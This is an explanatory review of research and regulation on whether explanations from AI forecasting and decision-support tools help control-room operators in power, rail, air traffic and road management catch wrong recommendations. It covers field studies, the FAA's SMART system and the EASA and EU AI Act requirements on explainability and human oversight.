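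Realistic tests also make it hard to isolate the effect of a display. SINTEF (2018) slides describe a 2009 nuclear simulator experiment that varied transparency along with staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity. Licensed crews are scarce, so researchers try to learn several things from each session, but with few crews they are unlikely to detect a modest effect of any one factor.

Evidence from other fields is somewhat more favourable. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency mostly helped. When people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, they tended to perform better without a heavier workload. About half of the experiments were military and one was nuclear, but none came from a power grid or a railway.

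Eight of the 17 used the three-level model by Chen and colleagues. Skraaning and colleagues consider the evidence for that model weak. Researchers who applied it put different information at the same level, so their experiments did not test the same thing, and the results for workload and trust were inconsistent. Skraaning and colleagues also point out that trust depends on many things besides how much a system discloses. In the ACAT trial, for example, the engineer mainly wanted better recommendations and the names of the substations.

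### A display for settling conflicts between trains

A railway conflict arises when two trains need the same stretch of track at the same time. Signalling equipment prevents a collision, and a dispatcher decides which train goes first. At the Italian infrastructure company RFI, a rule-based system already proposes a solution. Schlegel, Jentner and colleagues report in *Visual Analytics for Supporting Conflict Resolution in Large Railway Networks* that most dispatchers don't use it because it doesn't explain its decisions.

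That diagnosis may be right, but the paper offers no data to support it and mentions another possible reason. Many conflicts involve the same two trains at the same time every day, so experienced dispatchers already know what to do. An explanation would not make the proposal more useful to them, but it could help newcomers or dispatchers covering an unfamiliar region, whom Schlegel and colleagues also have in mind.

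Their prototype uses two layers of prediction. A decision tree based on dispatchers' experience uses features such as the train type, the time of day and the last delay to choose a machine-learning model suited to the case. That model predicts the consequences of letting each train go first. The dispatcher sees the path through the tree, the three features that matter most to the chosen model, and the predicted consequences for both trains. Two timetables side by side show how each choice would affect other traffic, and another panel shows how dispatchers settled similar conflicts before.

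The timetables are probably the most useful part for catching errors. A dispatcher who knows that a freight train cannot wait at a certain station can see from the timetable that a plan won't work, which a list of three important features would not show. Schlegel and colleagues kept the display sparse because dispatchers typically look only about 30 minutes ahead, since after that the knock-on effects become too complicated to follow.

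The prototype could also make overconfidence worse by letting a dispatcher who disagrees with the choice of model select a different branch of the tree and see what another model predicts. In the paper's invented example, the dispatcher does this, finds that the other train now has the advantage, and gives it priority. The decision improved if his objection to the original model was sound, but if he simply preferred the other train, he used the tool to find a prediction that supported his preference. Schlegel and colleagues name confirmation bias as a risk when dispatchers rely on their own judgement, but their prototype gives dispatchers a new way to act on that bias.

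The panel of past decisions can also mislead. A dispatcher who sees that colleagues followed the model in nine out of ten similar cases may take this as proof of its accuracy, although it shows only that they agreed with it. Showing predicted delays beside actual ones would be better evidence, but only for the train order that the dispatcher chose, because nobody observes the delays that the other order would have caused.

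RFI's experts helped design the prototype, but Schlegel and colleagues demonstrate it only on invented cases. They report no trial with dispatchers, so their expectation that the prototype will increase trust remains untested.

Other rail projects also offer little evidence on this question. *Explainable real-time predictive analytics on employee workload in digital railway control rooms* (Sobrie, Verschelde and Roets, 2024) describes explained forecasts developed for the Belgian company Infrabel, but these predict how busy control-room staff will be and are meant for their managers. Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, has demonstrated a system that lists actions for handling failed equipment. That demonstration concerns how well operators can manage a disruption, not how they respond to explanations.

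*Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) reviews research on these systems across industries and analyses 25 recent studies in depth. Twelve dealt with trust, seven with explainability and five with both. Fewer than half of the 25 involved users in evaluating the tool. Two studies concerned railways, and in one of them researchers interviewed users about SHAP explanations and how these affected their trust. Interviews can reveal which reasons users find relevant, but not whether they would notice a wrong forecast.

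### Explanation and error in the same test

None of these power, nuclear and rail studies varied both the explanation and the accuracy of a forecast, so they can't show whether explanations help operators catch errors or lead them to accept more of them. The evidence from water and gas is no better. Mancuso and colleagues analysed 25 studies, of which one came from oil and gas and one from district heating, but neither dealt with explainability, and none of the 25 concerned water supply.

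AI4REALNET, a European research project on AI for power grids, railways and air traffic, may eventually supply such a test. Its partners include RTE, TenneT and the Swiss and German railways. The project's framework, by Leyli-abadi and colleagues, includes explanation as one of four ways AI can support an operator's learning. The other three are letting people explore a problem, prompting them to contribute their own ideas, and showing them patterns and biases in their past decisions. The framework is a design proposal with a worked example from grid management, not an experiment with operators.

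In an early 2026 overview in *AINETUS*, Bessa describes the project's software for power grids but gives no results from trials with operators. The developers planned to integrate the components at RTE in April 2026, and the project runs until March 2027. The software includes a function that predicts when the AI agent will fail and a dashboard that explains the agent's recommendations. Researchers could switch each of these on or off while grid engineers work through a mix of sound and faulty recommendations. The simulator would show which recommendations leave a line overloaded, so the researchers could count how many faulty ones the engineers accepted under each condition.

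## What operators say and do in their own work

In daily work, operators choose whether to look at an explanation, unlike in a simulator trial, where researchers show them one and record the response. Most operators have also spent years learning when to believe their tools. Interviews, surveys and observation can reveal when they want reasons and where their trust comes from. The studies below did not measure how many wrong forecasts the explanations helped people catch.

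### Eleven reasons for wanting an explanation

Fennedy and colleagues held video sessions of two to three and a half hours with each of eight licensed controllers, who came from four countries and averaged 7.8 years of experience. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system had detected a conflict and proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. The researchers then described eleven situations in which a controller might want to know the reason for the advisory. For each situation, they asked the controllers whether they would accept the advisory and whether they would need an explanation.

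| Situation | Answers from the eight controllers |
|---|---|
| Writing a report on the decision | 8 needed an explanation |
| Justifying the decision to a supervisor | 7 needed one |
| Seeing different advice for two similar conflicts | 6 needed one |
| Learning new ways to solve conflicts | 6 needed one |
| Disagreeing with the advisory | 4 needed one |
| Adjusting the advisory | 4 needed one |
| Weighing the effect on another sector | 4 needed one |
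| Doubting an unfamiliar system | 1 needed one, 2 wanted one on request, 5 found it unnecessary |
| Agreeing with the advisory | 1 wanted one on request, 7 did not need one |

The controllers also expressed a strong need for explanations in the other two situations, which were checking that an advisory was safe and investigating a possible bias in the system.

Controllers ranked the most popular uses for an explanation as the least important. Of the eleven situations, safety ranked first, with a median rank of 1.5, and reports and supervisors ranked last, at 9.25 and 9.5. With only eight people, the differences in rank were not significant overall (p = 0.098). Some controllers thought that reports and briefings were a manager's concern and had no direct effect on live traffic. A designer who knew only that all eight controllers wanted explanations could easily build the wrong display.

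An explanation written for a report may also be a poor check on the decision, because a text that defends the decision afterwards gives readers no reason to doubt it. Two controllers liked the idea that "AI could write it in a way that protects me".

The answers about doubt and agreement matter more for calibration. One controller said that controllers who distrusted the AI would probably be sceptical of any explanation it gave, and most would reject an advisory from a system they doubted. All eight would accept an advisory that matched their own assessment. By their own account, then, most would ignore the explanation when they wrongly doubted good advice or wrongly agreed with bad advice. An explanation would have more influence when a controller was undecided or suspected that the AI had noticed something. One said that in such a case it could completely change the decision.

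These are predictions about an imaginary system. The questions also told controllers whether they agreed with the advisory or doubted it. In a real operations room, they would have to decide that for themselves, often with the advisory already on the screen.

### Errors that the operator and the AI share

Skipping the explanation after agreeing with the AI saves time and usually does no harm. But if the operator and the AI have made the same mistake, the operator will miss anything in the explanation that could reveal it.

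How much this matters depends on how often the operator and the AI system are wrong about the same case. In an invented example, each judges 1,000 times whether two aircraft will conflict, and each is wrong 100 times. In one version their errors are unrelated, and in the other many of them share a source, such as an outdated data feed.

| | Unrelated errors | Common source |
|---|---|---|
| They agree and are right | 810 | 860 |
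| They agree and are wrong | 10 | 60 |
| They disagree and the AI is wrong | 90 | 40 |
| They disagree and the operator is wrong | 90 | 40 |

An operator who reads explanations only after a disagreement can catch 90 of the AI's 100 errors when the errors are unrelated, but only 40 when many have a common source. Agreed answers are also wrong more often when many errors have a common source, at 6.5 per cent (60 of 920) compared with 1.2 per cent (10 of 820).

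The controllers' habit is therefore sensible if errors are mostly unrelated, because they would have to read 82 explanations on average to find one wrong answer among those they agreed with. If the errors had a common source, controllers would have to read about 15, which may be worthwhile where a missed conflict could be fatal.

Reading the explanation might still not help, because it may draw on the same stale feed as the operator. It can expose a shared error only if it includes something the operator has not used, such as the age of the data or a second source that disagrees. One controller suggested a "Why?" button, which would suit an operator with a question, but an operator who agrees with the AI has no reason to press it. A display could instead interrupt when an independent source contradicts the forecast, whether or not the operator has accepted it.

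Experiments with Dutch police officers suggest that professionals welcome advice that confirms what they think. In *Just Like I Thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition. Selten's earlier account of the research (2021) covers 124 officers and reports signs of confirmation bias but not of automation bias. Wrong advice from a computer may not easily mislead such officers when they are already right, but advice that repeats their mistake will probably strengthen it. Police decisions differ from control-room decisions, though, and usually allow more time.

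Jirak, Van Rooy and Saroukanoff (2026), in *Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations*, surveyed 66 seafarers and nautical students, about half of them captains or officers of the watch. Participants assessed possible collisions at sea, then saw an assistant's decision with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. Few said they had changed their plans (the median answer was 2 out of 5). But the assistant was always right and most participants had already reached the right answer, so this does not show that they would resist bad advice. Some worried about faulty sensors and false GPS signals. The survey included neither, but on a real ship a false position could mislead both the officer and the assistant.

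### Rail signallers and automatic route setting

An automatic system has set routes for trains on parts of the British railway for decades. It follows the timetable and uses algorithms to decide which train should go first when some are late. It does not show which route it will set next, so signallers use their experience to judge when to step in. They can turn it off, block it on one stretch of track, or set a route before it does.

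Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied 21 signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres. All were men who had used the system for at least five years. A researcher watched each signaller for 90 minutes in the late afternoon, recording his activity every five seconds, and then asked him to rate 19 statements about the system. On average, signallers spent 48 per cent of the time monitoring, 9 per cent intervening and 22 per cent on "quiet time", such as chatting or reading a newspaper.

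Some workstations are busier than others, so Balfe and colleagues compared each signaller with the others observed at the same one. The eight who intervened least agreed more strongly than the five who intervened most that they understood how Automated Route Setting (ARS) worked and why it made its decisions. They also agreed more strongly with the statement "I trust ARS". The two groups' ratings of the system's competence did not differ significantly. Balfe and colleagues suggest that understanding may matter more than competence for trust in real safety-critical systems, where basic reliability is usually high.

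The signallers all used the same system, which gave no reasons for its routing decisions, so differences in their understanding must have come from the signallers themselves, for example from their experience or confidence. These differences don't show that giving a reason for each decision would calibrate signallers' trust. Those who intervened least were also more likely to agree that the system "gives explicit information on its intended actions", although it gave everyone the same information. A generally favourable attitude may have raised all their ratings.

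The study also did not test signallers' understanding or record which routing decisions were good. A signaller who seldom intervenes may know when the system needs help, or may be letting poor decisions through. Signallers with more quiet time were more likely to believe the system was right when they were unsure about one of its decisions. That could reflect well-founded confidence or complacency, which Balfe and colleagues raise as a possibility.

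The statistical evidence is moderate. Nineteen statements and three activities (monitoring, intervention and quiet time) allow 57 comparisons. Nine were significant, and chance alone would produce about three. A single session is also a rough guide to a signaller's habits. The researchers happened to observe one man twice at the same workstation, on two days when traffic was reportedly running smoothly, and he intervened much more on one day than on the other.

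The signallers' views on where the system works well are better evidence that they had learned when to trust it. All agreed that it performs well in normal running, but they strongly disagreed that it performs well during disruption. They had learned this without explanations of individual decisions, and this kind of knowledge helped people in the experiments by Rieger and colleagues. Of the three statements about understanding, the one about *why* the system makes its decisions scored lowest, so explaining those decisions might help signallers understand them. They would need the explanations most during disruption, but that is also when they have the least time to read.

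### How controllers learn a tool's weaknesses

Air traffic controllers learn about their tools in much the same way, but with more help from colleagues. For an earlier paper from their UK air traffic control research, Procter and Rouncefield (2025, in *Trustworthy AI*) observed two operations rooms and simulator training. They also held discussions, averaging an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college.

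One controller described a tool that warned of possible conflicts when an aircraft was about to climb. At least half of the warnings were false, and the controller had to get good at "weeding out the spurious conflict alerts". Another said that 90 per cent of what a tool did was "spot on". They may have been talking about different tools, but both figures could be true of the same one. If a tool assesses 100 pairs of aircraft, warns about 20 and makes no errors except 10 false warnings, half of its warnings are false but 90 per cent of its assessments are right. A controller who hears only the second figure would trust the warnings too much.

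Procter and Rouncefield call the pattern of strong and weak areas a tool's "trust contours". Controllers learn where a tool is weak by using it and being caught out. They also notice which shortcuts their colleagues take and discuss why. They do this within a *watch*, a group of controllers, assistants and engineers who share a shift pattern. Different watches use the same tools in slightly different ways.

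Sharing experience of a tool helps controllers most when a fault is rare. If a tool makes a particular mistake once in every 1,000 hours of use, a controller who uses it for 100 hours a month will see the mistake about once in ten months, but ten such controllers who compare notes will hear of it about once a month. Sharing can also spread a bad rule. If a watch decides that a certain warning is always false, its newest member may learn to dismiss the warning without ever having checked it. The ethnography has no count of the real warnings that controllers dismissed, so it shows how they learn to judge their tools but not how accurately they judge them.

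Formal training relies heavily on explanation. All eight controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues said explanations had been very important when they were trainees. Instructors pause a simulation to point at the radar picture, or go through a recording afterwards. But different instructors explain the same situation differently, and experienced ones can find it hard to put automatic skills into words. Some trainees hesitate to ask for fear of looking foolish. Software that gives reasons could help, since a trainee can question it repeatedly without embarrassment and take time to read the answer.

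The ethnography implies that reasons given during live work should help controllers connect a tool's behaviour with the circumstances. A controller who reads "Conflict forecast because the tool assumes a slow climb" can use that reason the next time a fast-climbing aircraft triggers the same warning. A list of factors that changes from case to case, with no visible connection to when the tool fails, is much harder to learn from. A software update could also make a watch's shared knowledge obsolete without anyone noticing, so controllers would need to know which behaviour had changed.

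Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) tried out reasons of this kind in a follow-up study, *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*. They asked controllers to think aloud while two AI agents directed traffic in a simulated sector. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one instruction at a time. The other, Falcon, plans the routes of several aircraft together. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to its decision and also showed Falcon's plans.

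Marking the aircraft that the agent, Hawk, considered relevant let controllers diagnose one of its mistakes. Hawk had treated one aircraft as a risk because another was catching up with it, but the difference in speed was only 12 knots. At that rate the faster aircraft needs 25 minutes to gain 5 nautical miles, so the controllers concluded that the slower one was never relevant. They already had the knowledge they needed to check Hawk's reason against the radar picture.

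Controllers found Falcon harder to follow because it showed so much at once. Even when they understood an agent, they did not necessarily trust it. One controller described growing more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that transparency lets controllers decide whether to trust an agent but does not guarantee that they will.

These findings are preliminary, and the paper does not report how many controllers took part. The controllers' task was to watch the agents and judge them, so they probably noticed more than they would while handling traffic. The mistakes they describe made the agents overcautious or inefficient. An agent that leaves a dangerous aircraft unmarked would be a harder test, because the display would draw attention away from that aircraft.

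### Road traffic centres and their forecasts

Road operators have been considering forecasts for years, but researchers have rarely studied how they respond to explanations. *User Requirements* (Finer, Tampere and Frederix, 2012) reports an early 2012 consultation of traffic control centres in the UK, the Netherlands and Belgium about short-term traffic forecasts. Fifteen responded. All 14 that answered a question about accuracy agreed it would influence whether they used forecasts, eight of them strongly. Eleven of 12 wanted evidence that forecasts had worked elsewhere, but only five of 14 thought acceptance by their own staff would affect the choice.

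The questionnaire did not list explanations among these factors, so the answers do not show whether anyone wanted them. Most centres favoured a display with a map of coloured roads and alerts for abnormal conditions, with as little manual work as possible.

Only four of the 15 centres had tried forecasts, and all four were at least partly dissatisfied. One gave up after testing a tool offline, partly because it poorly predicted the consequences of incidents, its most important use. Another complained about the work of producing a forecast for every four-hour shift. The other two were still developing their systems. As with route setting on the railway, the tools helped least in abnormal conditions, when operators most needed them. An explanation would not have solved that problem, though it might have shown operators that a forecast was based on normal traffic.

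Many centres wanted forecasts to be about 80 per cent accurate, but generally did not say what they meant by this. The figure could mean a forecast journey time is never more than 20 per cent out, so a 30-minute journey might be forecast at anything from 24 to 36 minutes. It could also mean one forecast in five is wrong. Operators need to know which meaning applies before they can use the figure to decide how much to trust a forecast.

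Recent material on road operators covers who makes decisions in more detail than how they make them. *Smart deployment of road inspectors*, from the Dutch road agency Rijkswaterstaat, describes a tool that recommends how to deploy inspectors to incidents. A traffic controller always decides whether to accept the recommendation, but this rule does not show how often controllers question the tool's recommendations. In the United States, *Human AI Collaboration in TMC Operations* (2025) proposed research on AI decision support in traffic management centres, but it was not funded.

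### When words and behaviour differ

Operators are the best source on why they find an explanation irrelevant or a display irritating, but they are less reliable at predicting their own behavior. When the controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues imagined disagreeing with an advisory, they more often said they would reject it than accept it. In the TAPAS simulations, controllers tended to accept a solution that worked even when they would have chosen another. The two groups were considering different systems, but it is also easier to insist on your own solution in an interview than while other aircraft are waiting.

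Observing operators at work can correct a misleading impression from a trust questionnaire. Only one signaller turned off automatic route setting during the 24 observations, and the rest left it running and stepped in where they thought necessary. Yet the signallers' overall trust in the system was neutral, and three strongly disagreed that they trusted it. Trust ratings also did not predict how much time signallers spent monitoring, although Balfe and colleagues had expected those with less trust to monitor more.

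Observations can be ambiguous too. When signallers sat back with their hands behind their heads, as they sometimes did, the researchers could not always tell whether they were looking at the screens. Eye tracking could settle that. To find out whether a signaller was right to leave a decision alone, researchers would also need to work out how the alternative would have affected the trains.

People may be least reliable when they judge who is at risk of over-reliance. In the survey by Jirak and colleagues, seafarers were particularly worried that junior officers might stop thinking for themselves or never learn to judge traffic. Inexperience may well increase the risk, but the experiments with radiologists and airport screeners suggest that experienced people are at risk too.

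## AI forecasting tools in service and the rules on explaining them

In autumn 2026, US air traffic facilities began receiving recommendations from an AI forecasting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories). The system is large and well publicised, but its published results cover minutes and fuel saved, not how often its forecasts are right or how operators respond to them.

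### What SMART forecasts

The FAA's SMART software forecasts where and when the airspace will become crowded. The agency's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, lists the software's inputs as airline schedules, weather, airport capacity and airspace conditions. SMART uses these to predict traffic flows and recommend routes and departure times, mostly before aircraft take off. The FAA gave the contract to Air Space Intelligence (ASI), a start-up whose software airlines already use. In *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the U.S. Department of Transportation said the software would let the FAA deal with delays days, weeks or even months ahead.

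Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has also described something closer to conflict detection. In April remarks quoted by Travel Tomorrow, he said a controller could learn of a conflict an hour and a half or two hours ahead, instead of 15 minutes. A forecast made that early can't be precise about two particular aircraft. At 480 knots, an aircraft that takes off five minutes late is 40 nautical miles behind its forecast position, eight times the usual minimum separation. A forecast that a sector will have too many aircraft at 17:00 is more reliable, because one late flight changes the count by only one.

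Weather is the other main use. The FAA now closes large rectangles of airspace around storms, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could fly through. SMART is meant to show how the weather will develop, so that traffic can use the gaps. The rectangles waste airspace but leave a margin for error, and a forecast gap may close before the aircraft arrive. A detailed picture of a storm can make the forecast look more certain than it is. Lee and See's warning about pilots who followed an aid more readily when it came with detailed pictures seems relevant.

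### From the forecast to the controller

FAA specialists in Washington analyse SMART's output and send recommendations to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them to individual facilities. Local managers then decide whether to carry them out, according to Ryan's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (2026). Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), quoting the technology site Ars Technica, reports that local controllers decide. In both accounts a person makes the decision, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

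The FAA has announced a "comprehensive visualization" of routes, traffic and weather. The agency's fact sheet does not mention reasons for individual forecasts or confidence levels, though the specialists' screens may show both. A map of the storm and the proposed route would let a specialist check some recommendations directly, much as the diagrams of safe headings did in MAHALO.

It is also unclear how much of this reaches the facility. Suppose a local manager knows that a military exercise has ended early and its airspace is free again. If she receives only an instruction to route flights around that airspace, she can't tell whether SMART's data included the change. The Washington specialists can see the data but may not know about the exercise.

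Several layers of review can catch more errors than one, provided each layer really checks. If the specialists catch 60 per cent of bad recommendations, and the command centre and the local facility each catch half of those that reach them, only 10 per cent get through (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the two later offices skip their checks because they assume the specialists have done them, 40 per cent get through. An explanation could help by listing what the specialists checked for the facility to see, which is different from explaining why the model made its forecast.

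### Minutes saved and forecasts missed

The FAA's main published result is that SMART helped reroute 180 flights after its launch on 21 September, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That averages fewer than four flights a day up to 10 November. *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026), an Associated Press report, also cites a flight from Tampa to Dallas that the agency says arrived 42 minutes sooner.

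These figures leave out the recommendations that people declined. The FAA would have reported the same 180 flights if people had accepted 180 of 200 SMART recommendations, which would suggest high reliance, or 180 of 1,800, which would suggest considerable doubt. The savings also depend on an estimate of how long each flight would have taken on a route it didn't fly.

There appear to be no published figures on SMART's forecast accuracy, how often people override it, or how much controllers trust it. The FAA could measure accuracy without an experiment by taking the sectors where nobody acted on a forecast and comparing the number of aircraft SMART predicted with the number that came. Those sectors would not be typical, since people act on the most worrying forecasts, but the comparison would still give operators a record to judge the system by.

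### The company, the union and Congress

ASI's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, told NPR in October that "the AI does the math" and that the human operator decides whether to take the recommendation. The FAA presents SMART as a planning layer that works alongside its existing systems. In Flying's *FAA Developing ATC Tech to Predict the Future* (2026), Frank Matus of the technology company Thales also described a planning tool in April, one that makes predictions from six months to a few hours ahead. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026) quotes a project participant as saying that the project did not focus on "safety critical functions". Ortutay and Funk report that the controllers' union has warned of staff shortages for more than a decade, but they do not quote the union on SMART.

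On 9 October more than two dozen members of Congress asked the FAA to suspend the Washington rollout until it had answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. In a letter of 13 October, House Democrats then asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. They wrote that front-line staff had had little or no input into SMART and limited training, and that the system might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or "hallucinate safety-critical information". Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, an early sceptic, said a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries, as Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

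The complaint about training bears most directly on trust. The signallers and controllers in the field studies learned their tools' weaknesses by using them for years and talking with colleagues, but nobody has used SMART for that long. The lawmakers also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART had to meet before it went national. If the 90 days began at launch, they would end on 20 December. The FAA extended the system to all 22 en-route centres on 10 November, the fiftieth day by that count, and Ryan notes that the agency did not address the questions about testing and training in its announcement. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) also reports the expansion.

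### The ground stop of 13 November

Three days later, the FAA stopped departures across the country from about 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the agency's ageing telecommunications network. Duffy said that SMART could not have contributed because it is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems that controllers use to track aircraft. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, said there was no sign that hackers or AI were involved. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) adds that the investigation was still open.

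According to Ortutay and Funk, ASI also denied that SMART, any of its other products or its integration with the FAA had caused the stop. Nobody has published evidence to the contrary. The episode is therefore no reason to trust SMART's forecasts more or less.

### Results from road and power operators

Other operators have published results, but not the ones needed to judge trust. In Las Vegas, road and police agencies used Waycare to forecast where crashes were likely on Interstate 15, then sent patrol cars and posted warnings there. After a pilot that began in 2018, they reported 17 per cent fewer primary crashes, which are crashes not caused by an earlier one.

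That is a worthwhile result if it holds up, but a patrol car slows drivers wherever it is parked, so crashes might have fallen even with mediocre forecasts. Scoring the forecasts is also difficult, because when a patrol prevents a predicted crash, the forecast looks like a false alarm. To separate the effect of the forecasts from that of the patrols, the agencies would have had to leave some high-risk stretches without patrols, or send some patrols to stretches chosen without the system.

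In the power sector, TenneT has been more open about GridOptions than the FAA has about SMART, since its evaluation with eight operators included measures of trust and usability. None of the test situations contained poor advice. EM-Power, an energy trade event, advertises a session on AI in grid control rooms with the sensible claim that trust requires real-world deployment, validation and human oversight as well as accuracy. Grid companies could do much of that validation with their own records, which already show the load each line carried after each forecast.

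### What Europe's aviation regulator means by explainability

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). Level 1 covers AI that assists a person, and Level 2 covers AI that works with a person as a team. A delay forecast or a proposed new heading would normally fall under Level 1. The guidance is not binding by itself, but EASA has based formal specifications on it and opened a consultation on them in November 2025.

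EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information, with suitable detail and timing, about how an AI application produces its results. It distinguishes two kinds by audience. *Operational explainability* is for end users such as pilots and controllers, who need to act on an output. *Development and post-operational explainability* is for the engineers who build the system, the authorities that approve it and the investigators who examine it after an incident.

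This division would settle some of the disagreements in the controller studies. All eight controllers interviewed by Fennedy and colleagues wanted explanations for written reports, which EASA would mostly place in the second group. Planners in the TAPAS trial thought details of the algorithm's steps belonged in training and certification, not on the working screen. A SHAP chart with 30 inputs may be a great help to an engineer looking for a faulty sensor but no use to a controller with an aircraft on final approach.

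For operational explanations, EASA asks developers to identify which outputs need explaining, present the reasons clearly, and match the detail and timing to the task and the user's expertise. The user should be able to ask for more. Developers should also make sure the explanation is valid and the user can use it to judge whether the system's decision is appropriate. With the last of these, EASA comes closest to asking for explanations that help people catch errors.

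EASA also wants the system to monitor whether its inputs are within the conditions it was designed for, and to indicate its confidence in its outputs. An alert that today's wind is outside the range of the training data gives a controller a reason to doubt the forecast, which a list of influential factors may not. Such an alert would not catch the stale feed in the invented flight example, because a twenty-minute-old position can still be within the normal range.

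### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act (2024) sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Air traffic control and railways are not on that list. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes rules under aviation and railway law. This is one reason for EASA's consultation.

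Whether the Act's duties apply depends largely on whether a tool is a "safety component", defined as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. For infrastructure, the Act's preamble narrows this to systems that directly protect people or installations but are not needed for the infrastructure to work, such as water-pressure monitoring. A system that detects a stopped lorry so that operators can close the lane probably qualifies, while a forecast of next weekend's traffic probably does not. A tool like GridOptions is harder to classify because it plans ahead, but a bad plan could leave a line overloaded. A developer who wanted to avoid the duties would have reason to say, as the participant in the FAA's project did, that the tool was not focused on safety-critical functions.

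For systems that qualify, three articles matter most to operators. Article 13, on transparency, requires the system to be clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider, usually the developer, must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that may reduce it and, where applicable, the system's ability to give information that explains its output.

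Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the Act mentions particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Nearly every tool in a control room is a system of this kind.

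Article 26 requires the organisation that runs the control room to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, to monitor the system, and to keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

Article 86 of the Act also provides a right to an explanation, which belongs to people significantly affected by certain AI-assisted decisions and not to operators. The article expressly excludes the category for road traffic and utilities, so a household that loses power because an operator followed a bad recommendation cannot use it to ask why.

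The Act as adopted in 2024 applies its high-risk duties to road and utility systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying that date for these systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Whether a road or grid operator must already comply therefore depends on whether the amendment has taken effect, which readers can check in the current consolidated text of the Act. Tools on the market before the start date are covered only if their design changes significantly, although the 2024 text requires systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030 in any case. Many control rooms could thus keep using an older forecasting tool for years without meeting Article 13 or 14.

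### Supplying an explanation or showing that it works

Neither EASA's guidance nor the Act explicitly requires a developer to show that people catch more wrong forecasts with the explanation than without it. EASA asks that users be able to judge a decision from its explanation, and an applicant would have to offer some evidence of that. But EASA does not set a minimum share of errors for users to catch or call for a comparison group without explanations. A developer could ask ten controllers whether the reasons were clear and relevant and get very positive answers, even if the explanation made them accept more mistakes.

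The Act offers somewhat more room for a strict reading. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system *effectively*, and Article 9 requires providers to manage foreseeable risks and test the system against metrics set in advance. Over-reliance is foreseeable, since the Act mentions it. A regulator could argue that a provider who has never tested how operators respond to wrong forecasts does not know whether oversight is effective. However, the provider chooses the metrics, and the model's accuracy is much easier to measure than the operator's behaviour.

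The duty to keep operators aware of automation bias is probably the weakest safeguard. Airport screeners tested by Huegli and colleagues missed more knives despite a warning about misplaced frames. The duty to disclose the circumstances that reduce accuracy has better support, because people in experiments by Rieger and colleagues performed better when they knew about a specific weakness of the system. To help on shift, the warning has to reach the operator in a usable form, such as "unreliable in fog", rather than as an average accuracy of 87 per cent in the instructions.

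Regulators have reason to hesitate before requiring more testing. A large enough test would be expensive, and a small developer might drop explanations altogether if each one needed its own trial. A regulator could limit the requirement to tools where a missed error might injure someone, and accept replays of recorded traffic instead of a full simulation.

A display could meet most of these requirements and still make operators worse at catching errors. For example, the conversational display in the drone study by Nguyen and colleagues would probably have passed.
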